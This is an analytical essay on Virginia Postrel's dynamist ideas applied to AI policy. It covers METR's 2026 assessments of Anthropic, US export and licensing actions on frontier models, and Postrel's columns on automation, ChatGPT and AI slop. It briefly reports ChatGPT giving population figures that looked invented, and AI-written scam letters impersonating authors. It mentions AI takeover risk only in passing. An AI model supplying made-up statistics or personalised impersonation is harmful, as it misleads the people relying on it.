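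METR had much wider access for a different study, published in November, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The evaluators disclose in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that this time Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. The company said it was protecting information that could help other developers. The evaluators could still publish their main conclusions. In a companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), they agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

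Postrel's fourth rule protects both competition and criticism, which conflict here. A company that had to publish its research methods would lose some of the reward for finding them, but a reader who cannot see the evidence has to take METR's word. Toner asked for an "ecosystem" of auditors. With several auditors, a mistake by one would be more likely to be found, provided that the companies don't choose them.

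### The 2026 checks on new models

On 2 June 2026, a year after Toner's essay, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI that created something like a licence for frontier models, so the comparison below is neither hers nor Postrel's. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* explains that the order directs national security agencies to build a classified test of how well AI models can attack computer systems. Developers may then ask whether an unreleased model is capable enough to count, and give the government early access to it. The order states that it creates no mandatory licence.

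Ten days later the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's two most advanced models, Fable and Mythos, and the public lost access to them until 1 July. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and in July the administration cleared it for everyone. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* sets out this sequence and concludes that the steps together make a licensing regime, though no single one does. Its writer, Adam Conner, later noted in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), on the legal site Lawfare, that the administration had still not published its framework, so outsiders could not tell which models it covers or who may read it. People other than the president's opponents on the left share the judgement. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What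 Should Be Done* (2026), the writer recalls predicting an involuntary preapproval system when Trump signed the order.

The arrangement does worst on Postrel's third rule, which is about commitments that people can understand and rely on. A developer read in June that no licence existed and found out within a fortnight that the government could take a model off the market. It can't plan around a framework that it may not have seen. Under the second rule, categories should be general. A capability test would provide such a category, but the government acted against two named products of one company with which it was already in a legal fight. Secrecy weakens the fourth rule, because rivals and critics cannot dispute undisclosed reasons. Moving the release decision from the developer to officials goes against the first rule, although those officials may know things about foreign hackers that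 the developer does not.

This is control without the written plan that Postrel's technocrats at least provide. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* describes it as part of a wider preference for executive discretion over ordinary rulemaking. A licence set out in a statute, with public criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal, would still be stasist but would do much better on the third and fourth rules. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let a president restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure and judicial review. This proposal is closer to Postrel's rules than the supposedly voluntary system it would replace.

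The 2026 system still has points in its favor. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability, may have been legitimate. In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights welcomes the test itself as something any serious oversight would need. The delays also lasted only weeks, and giving trusted partners a few weeks to repair their systems is roughly what Toner meant by an adaptation buffer. She could support the delay and still object to how the government imposed it.

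### Objections from speed and coarseness

A week after Toner's essay appeared, David Manheim published a reply, "The Fragility of Naive Dynamism", in his newsletter, *Exploring Cooperation*. He thinks she picked a key dimension and doubts that they disagree, but he worries about the speed of change. In game theory, players who meet repeatedly can learn to cooperate if the game stays the same for long enough. A new technology changes what each player can gain, and if such changes come fast enough, the players no longer know which game they are in. Lasting commitments and competing sets of rules, the third and fifth items on Postrel's list, both take time to develop, and rapid AI progress may not give them that time.

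Postrel has part of an answer, since she wants the most general rules to stay fixed so that people can plan while everything else changes. But AI can change a law's effect even if its wording stays the same. A right to sue for fraud protects people less if automated frauds multiply faster than courts can hear the cases. Speed is also a problem for planners. Manheim cites Alvin Toffler's prediction in *Future Shock* (1970) that technocracy would fail because it moves too slowly. If trial and error needs time and so does planning, the argument from speed mostly supports slowing down.

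Manheim also distinguishes building more from transforming society. More housing or cheaper energy has fairly predictable effects, and he would remove the obstacles to both. AI and synthetic biology can change the rules of social life, and he wants people to decide together whether to build smarter-than-human AI at all. His example of cars shows how hard it is to sort technologies beforehand. Cars improved transport, but he thinks they also helped bring about the sexual revolution by letting young couples get away from the neighbours. He also doesn't say who would enforce a collective decision on those who disagreed, and he rejects "better planning" as the remedy. Still, a society can treat superhuman AI differently from housing without classifying every invention.

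His third complaint is that innovators harm other people. Postrel accepted this for air pollution, which inspectors can measure. AI may instead create a small chance of a very large harm, which nobody can measure in the same way. A dynamist could support a general rule that developers carry insurance, which would let them choose their own precautions. That would work for harms such as a hacked hospital, but no insurer could pay for the loss of a civilisation.

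Another objection is that two categories are too few. In a passage that Knowledge Problem quotes from the book, Postrel writes that the two poles "increasingly define our political, intellectual, and cultural landscape", but she has also called her types only a model. In AI policy, "technocrat" covers both an official who wants all frontier research inside one government project and one who wants developers to fill in a form. The five rules are more useful here than the labels because a policy can satisfy some of them and fail others.

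People can also use the label in place of an answer about risk. Someone who calls a licence stasist is predicting that regulators will often be wrong and slow to find out. That is a serious objection, but it doesn't address how likely a catastrophe would be without the licence. Toner wrote her essay partly to stop people from using the label this way, and asked critics to judge the solutions "without being blind to the underlying problems". Someone who thinks an AI takeover is likely could accept her whole criticism of licensing and still support a licence as the lesser harm.

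## What Postrel herself says about AI and abundance

Thierer, Andreessen and Toner used Postrel's ideas in arguments about how dangerous AI is. Her own writing on AI is mostly about jobs, prose and junk email, and it continues the columns on automation that she began well before ChatGPT.

### Cotton, housework and the pace of automation

In her Bloomberg column *Lessons From a Slow-Motion Robot Takeover*, Postrel (2018) describes riding across a West Texas field in a $700,000 cotton stripper. Its owner could harvest 100 to 120 acres a day, up from 80 with his previous equipment, and no longer had to find half a dozen extra workers each autumn. A retired farmer estimated that on a good day the machine did the work of a thousand people pulling cotton by hand.

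Most of those people had left the fields decades earlier, and the machines had taken a long time to replace them. Mechanical harvesters existed in the 1920s but weren't widely used until after the Second World War, because farms still needed workers to hoe weeds and thin the plants. Chemicals had to replace hoeing. Gins had to install dryers, since machine-harvested cotton held more moisture, and breeders had to develop shorter plants whose bolls all appeared at once.

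Postrel counts the result as progress. Picking cotton was brutal work, and a racial caste system tied many black labourers in the South to the land. But she also cites the economists Wayne Grove and Craig Heinicke, who calculated that after the war mechanisation did twice as much to push workers out of cotton picking as higher wages did to draw them away. They found that the federal government had subsidised the machines but failed to cover displaced workers' losses. Postrel called helping such people a hard problem and doubted that a universal basic income would solve it, because government cheques can keep people in declining towns too long.

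She ended with computers. "Today the enemy is mental tedium," she wrote, citing the work of measuring lymph nodes on CT scans and checking Walmart's shelves for missing items. In a column on housework that the Minnesota Star Tribune carried, she argued that inventions people deride as job-killers look like liberation once women's unpaid labour counts as work. She reposted the column in October 2025.

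The cotton story is good evidence that a machine that does one step of a job is held back by the other steps. It is weaker evidence about how fast AI will spread, because a company can give its staff a chatbot on the computers they already have. Postrel partly allowed for faster change when she wrote that robots take their time, "at least until a certain point."

### Trying out ChatGPT

In April 2023, Postrel (2023) invited readers of *The Most Misnamed Generation* to compare two columns about President Joe Biden's aviator sunglasses. She had written one for Foreign Policy, and ChatGPT had written the other on 15 March, when she asked the new version for a column on the subject "in the style of Virginia Postrel". Postrel wrote that the glasses recall the triumphs of the twentieth century, as Donald Trump's red hats do, but without the hats' sense of loss. ChatGPT wrote that they "shield his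 eyes from the harsh glare of the political spotlight".

Postrel thought ChatGPT's column wasn't bad as generic filler, but it had less research behind it than her own and didn't sound like her. She was comparing it with her own work, and the test used only one prompt to a model that is now several generations old.

Her more practical complaint that month was that ChatGPT had saved her no time. While writing about ageing in Japan, she asked it what share of various populations was over 80. The figures looked wrong, and she couldn't tell whether it was making them up, so she had to check them against the cited sources.

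A year later, Postrel was more impressed by what AI could do to other people's jobs. In *Rethinking our vision for the future, with Virginia Postrel*, an interview for the Niskanen Center, she told Lindsey (2024) that AI would probably make a lot of white-collar work obsolete. Her example was the author of the press releases that fill her inbox, whom she pictured as a 25-year-old psychology graduate who "can write okay". She said that person would be out of a job, and she didn't know what they would do next.

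### A conversation about regulation

Postrel addressed AI policy most directly in the first episode of her podcast, *Dean Ball on AI regulation* (Postrel and Ball, 2024), on 25 September 2024. She and Dean Ball discussed AI law, "hard tech" and the conservative philosopher Michael Oakeshott. Ball was then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a free-market institute at George Mason University.

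Postrel's notes for the episode link to SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the most advanced AI models, and to Ball's essay "California's Effort to Strangle AI", in which he wrote that the bill would "apply the precautionary principle to all AI development". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill four days after the episode came out.

Postrel called Ball's newsletter excellent, and her old attacks on the precautionary principle make it likely that she sympathised with him. But inviting him as a guest and recommending his work does not amount to taking a position on the bill. She also called the software that transcribed the episode "astoundingly good".

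### Slop, scams and play

Postrel published her fullest essay on AI a year later, on 8 September 2025. *AI Slop and Human Play* defined slop as AI-generated content that is badly made, annoying, inauthentic and far too plentiful. She compared it with spam, which threatened to make email nearly useless around 2000 until statistical filters could recognise it. She suspected that an AI agent would similarly filter out slop. As for writers who feared the competition, she thought AI could replace much human "creativity" (the quotation marks are hers) and that nobody has a right to be paid for "routine brain work".

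The comparison with spam works best for a private inbox, where the owner can install a filter. Slop also turns up in shops, search results and book reviews, where it can mislead people who have no filter. By the following February, the problem had changed even in the inbox. Postrel reported that every other week or so she received an admiring letter from a supposed fellow author. One, signed J.K. Rowling, praised her history of textiles for connecting cloth with binary code. The novelist Neal Stephenson, whom somebody was also impersonating, told her he would have understood a scam sent to millions, but not letters written for one person at a time. Five months is too short to refute her forecast about filters, but she was sorting these letters by hand.

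Most of the September essay is about what people can make with AI. Locunity, a local news start-up, feeds recordings of council meetings to an AI system that writes them up, and plans to hire a human reporter in each area once it has enough subscribers. Daniel Golliher, who writes about New York, used an AI coding tool to build a simulator of the city's rent regulation. Users set the permitted increases and see how they affect the finances of different buildings. He needed little programming skill, but he had to know how the rules worked.

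Golliher's simulator is an almost perfect example of Postrel's first dynamist rule, that people should be able to act on their own knowledge, though Postrel doesn't make the connection herself. It suggests that dynamists can argue for AI without appealing to speed or growth, because the tools let someone with specialised knowledge build something without first persuading a software company that it is worth building.

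The essay's boldest claim is in its last lines: "AIs can't play. But they can help us play." It came out of a conversation with Greg Beato, who makes music videos about two idle robots called the Bro-Botz. He used several AI systems for the music and images, but the jokes and wordplay were his. They agreed that chess and Go have precise rules and a finite number of moves. In a rap battle the performers keep changing what the words mean, and Postrel thought AI might never master it. Beato had added "so far at least" to his own judgement of AI's language, but Postrel did not qualify her closing claim.

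The reasoning about rules has not held up. Nobody can list the legal moves in writing a computer program from a loose description, yet AI models now write such programs routinely. Postrel herself used Claude this way in April 2026 to make an interactive map of indoor plumbing from census data. The map showed that more than 35 percent of North Carolina households lacked full plumbing in 1960, the year she was born there. Coding tasks like this show that an endless range of possible moves is no barrier in itself, though they do not show that a model could win a rap battle.

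"Play" may also refer to enjoyment rather than winning. Postrel told Lindsey that her chapter on play in *The Future and Its Enemies* is largely about flow, the absorption people feel in an activity they enjoy. If she meant that AI systems don't enjoy anything, no performance, not even a brilliant rap, would prove her wrong.

In an aside in January 2026, Postrel wrote that she eagerly awaited the day when AI made Wikipedia obsolete, because she had no way to correct the bad entry on her. The remark sits oddly with her politics. Wikipedia is a highly dynamist institution, since strangers write, criticise and revise it under general rules. If a chatbot gave a bad account of her life, she would have no page to edit and no editor to argue with.

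### Winners, losers and gloomy reporters

In *Everyday ambition, everyday abundance, with Virginia Postrel*, published on 5 August, Lindsey (2026) asked Postrel where AI was taking work. She expected some shift from office jobs towards work in which a person's physical presence matters, and thought "it'll happen slowly". She also expected live concerts to become more important. One of her nephews makes high-end furniture and doors by hand, and uses AI to run the business. She predicted that colleges would divide into places for people who want to learn and finishing schools with football, because students who now write lousy papers will have AI write lousy papers for them.

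Lindsey was gloomier. He thought AI would greatly increase what people at the top could do, while many others handed their thinking over to it, and he expected political trouble if much of the office workforce came to feel as marginalised as factory workers had. Postrel agreed with him about low-productivity office jobs, and said she had contempt for the jobs but not for the people in them. But she expected winners and losers at every level. She gave the example of a recent conference on AI and music, where a Grammy-winning black producer had told her panel that people at places like Princeton worried about the new tools while those he called "urban" were already using them.

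That is one man's impression, and he gave it at an event run by the Abundance Institute, which also pays for her podcast. Musicians who accept such an invitation are probably more curious about AI than most. Her forecast is a reasonable guess based on the history of other machines, and she said she hates making predictions.

They also disagreed about why Americans are so pessimistic about AI. Lindsey thought people dreaded having nothing to do. Postrel said that was a worry for intellectuals, and that everybody else feared losing the income that pays for the mortgage, tuition and medical bills. She compared these people with the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines. She said the Luddites weren't idealists and had earlier benefited from spinning machines.

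Postrel laid part of the blame on journalism, which has been in a depression for at least 25 years. Reporters have seen friends lose jobs to the internet, and some have lost their own, and she thought this coloured how they covered AI. She compared it to being a steelworker in the 1980s and said her own income had suffered. She listed other causes too, including political polarisation and an ageing society. Her explanation of the coverage's tone is plausible, but she offered no evidence of how much the coverage changes what people believe, and a reporter's career troubles don't show whether a report is wrong.

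In all these pieces, Postrel treats AI as a tool that people use well or badly and as a force in the labour market. The mistakes she describes are a dull column, a false statistic and a flattering scam, all of which people survive. She does not discuss AI systems that pursue their own aims, human extinction or proposals to pause development, and no title in her newsletter archive from April 2025 to February 2026 suggests those subjects. The conversation with Ball is the most likely exception. It would be a mistake to read her silence as a judgement that the risks are imaginary, or to quote her as an authority against people who take them seriously.

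### An ally with reservations

Postrel has more to say about the abundance movement, which wants AI and much else built faster. She has long advised the Niskanen Center, and she went to the Abundance conference in Washington in September 2025 looking for a sponsor for *Everyday Abundance*, her history podcast. By mid-October, the Abundance Institute, a small organisation based largely in Utah, had agreed to pay for it. None of the eight episodes in the first season is about AI. She had already held her views on automation for years, so there's little reason to think the money shaped them.

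Postrel states her terms for the alliance most clearly in her review of *Abundance*, the 2025 book in which the journalists Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson urge their fellow progressives to build more. In the review, *Lawn-Sign Liberalism vs. Supply-Side Progressivism* (Reason, 18 March 2025), she praises their account of how well-meant rules came to block housing and clean energy. California's 1970 environmental quality law, for example, applied only to government projects until a court ruled two years later that it also covered a private development that needed a permit.

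Then she asked what the book leaves out: "More what? Who decides and how? Where does feedback come from?" Klein and Thompson lament that California failed to build high-speed rail while China laid 23,000 miles of it, but they don't ask whether Californians want it. China has also built cities where nobody wants to live. They regret that a programme for 500,000 electric-car chargers had opened only seven by March 2024. Postrel had heard Celinda Lake, a Democratic pollster, report that boasting about those chargers was the worst climate message she tested and moved voters towards the Republicans. Buyers like hybrids, but the book's plan doesn't include them.

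At a conference in 2022, before a panel he was moderating, Klein brought up *The Future and Its Enemies* and told Postrel, "I am a technocrat." Her review ends with this story. He made the remark three years before the review, though people sometimes take it as a reply. Postrel concluded that she and the authors were allies because they all think more is better than less, adding, "We can fight about the rest later."

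She described that later fight in PRINT Magazine's *The Technocratic Temptation*. In the mid-twentieth century, Los Angeles authorities cleared Chavez Ravine, where many Mexican-American families owned houses, and the site became Dodger Stadium. She wrote that the Dodgers might still be in Brooklyn if the team's owner had needed to buy out those families at prices they would accept. She would leave most building to markets and put a high burden of proof on government projects. She warned other enthusiasts that critics fear progress will mean "smart people sweeping away whatever you value and deciding how everyone will live".

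Postrel was writing about bulldozers, but many people would say the same of the companies building advanced AI. Her remedy doesn't easily apply to AI, because a translator whose job a model learns to do has no equivalent of a homeowner's ability to refuse to sell.

### Immigration and the turn against technology

Postrel's newest idea about the enemies of progress concerns immigration. Around 1970, the culture turned against technologies that extend human power over the physical world, a change Lindsey called the "anti-Promethean backlash". In 2025 Jason Crawford, founder of the Roots of Progress Institute, asked Postrel why the backlash came then, when earlier bursts of progress had made people want more.

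In a newsletter of 20 November 2025, Postrel argued that the United States had nearly closed its doors to immigrants in 1924, so Americans born from the late 1920s onward grew up with few immigrants their own age. Without classmates whose families had come looking for another chance, she suggested, they took prosperity for granted and set about protecting it. The immigrant share of the population reached its lowest point in 1970, the year of the first Earth Day.

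She calls this a hypothesis, and it has problems. Two things that happen in the same year in one country may be unrelated. She herself writes in her post that when migration to California picked up again in the 1980s, with many arrivals from abroad, it set off a movement to restrict building. Lindsey objected in 2026 that fifty years of mass immigration had not undone the backlash. Postrel replied that rules are hard to remove, but this doesn't explain why the mood behind the laws has lasted too.

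The difficulty is greater with AI. If growing up among immigrants makes people welcome new technology, young Americans should be keen on AI, but Postrel and Lindsey both treated the country's pessimism about it as a fact that needed explaining. Postrel also told Lindsey that if AI had arrived in 1968 or 1970, Americans would have seen it in light of postwar growth, as she thinks the Chinese see it now. This conflicts with her other account, in which Americans turned against technology in those same years.

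### How the movement divides over AI risk

People in the progress and abundance movement agree about housing far more than about AI. City Journal's reviewer of *Abundance* treats an "Age of AI" as one of the benefits to be gained, and warns that it won't arrive without a broad alliance for building. *Wizards and prophets of AI*, a draft essay on the Progress Forum, argues from inside the movement for taking the dangers seriously. It says that making technology safer is part of progress, and that the failure of past prophecies of doom doesn't show that this one is false. The people worried about AI are also generally in favour of technology, as Toner also said.

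Ball is somewhere in between. In *Let's Talk About AI X-Risk*, from his newsletter, he declined to call the eminent people who fear extinction flatly wrong, but complained that their arguments rely on abilities that may not exist, such as superhuman persuasion. He later spent five months in the White House as the main staff writer of the American AI Action Plan. When 80,000 Hours interviewed him afterwards, it introduced him as someone who is very sceptical of most proposals for governing AI but takes seriously the possibility that AI will upend society.

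Postrel hasn't said which of them she agrees with. Her rule for the coalition is to build now and argue later. That suits housing, because a city that permits the wrong buildings can change its zoning. People who think a mistake with AI could be irreversible will want to argue first.
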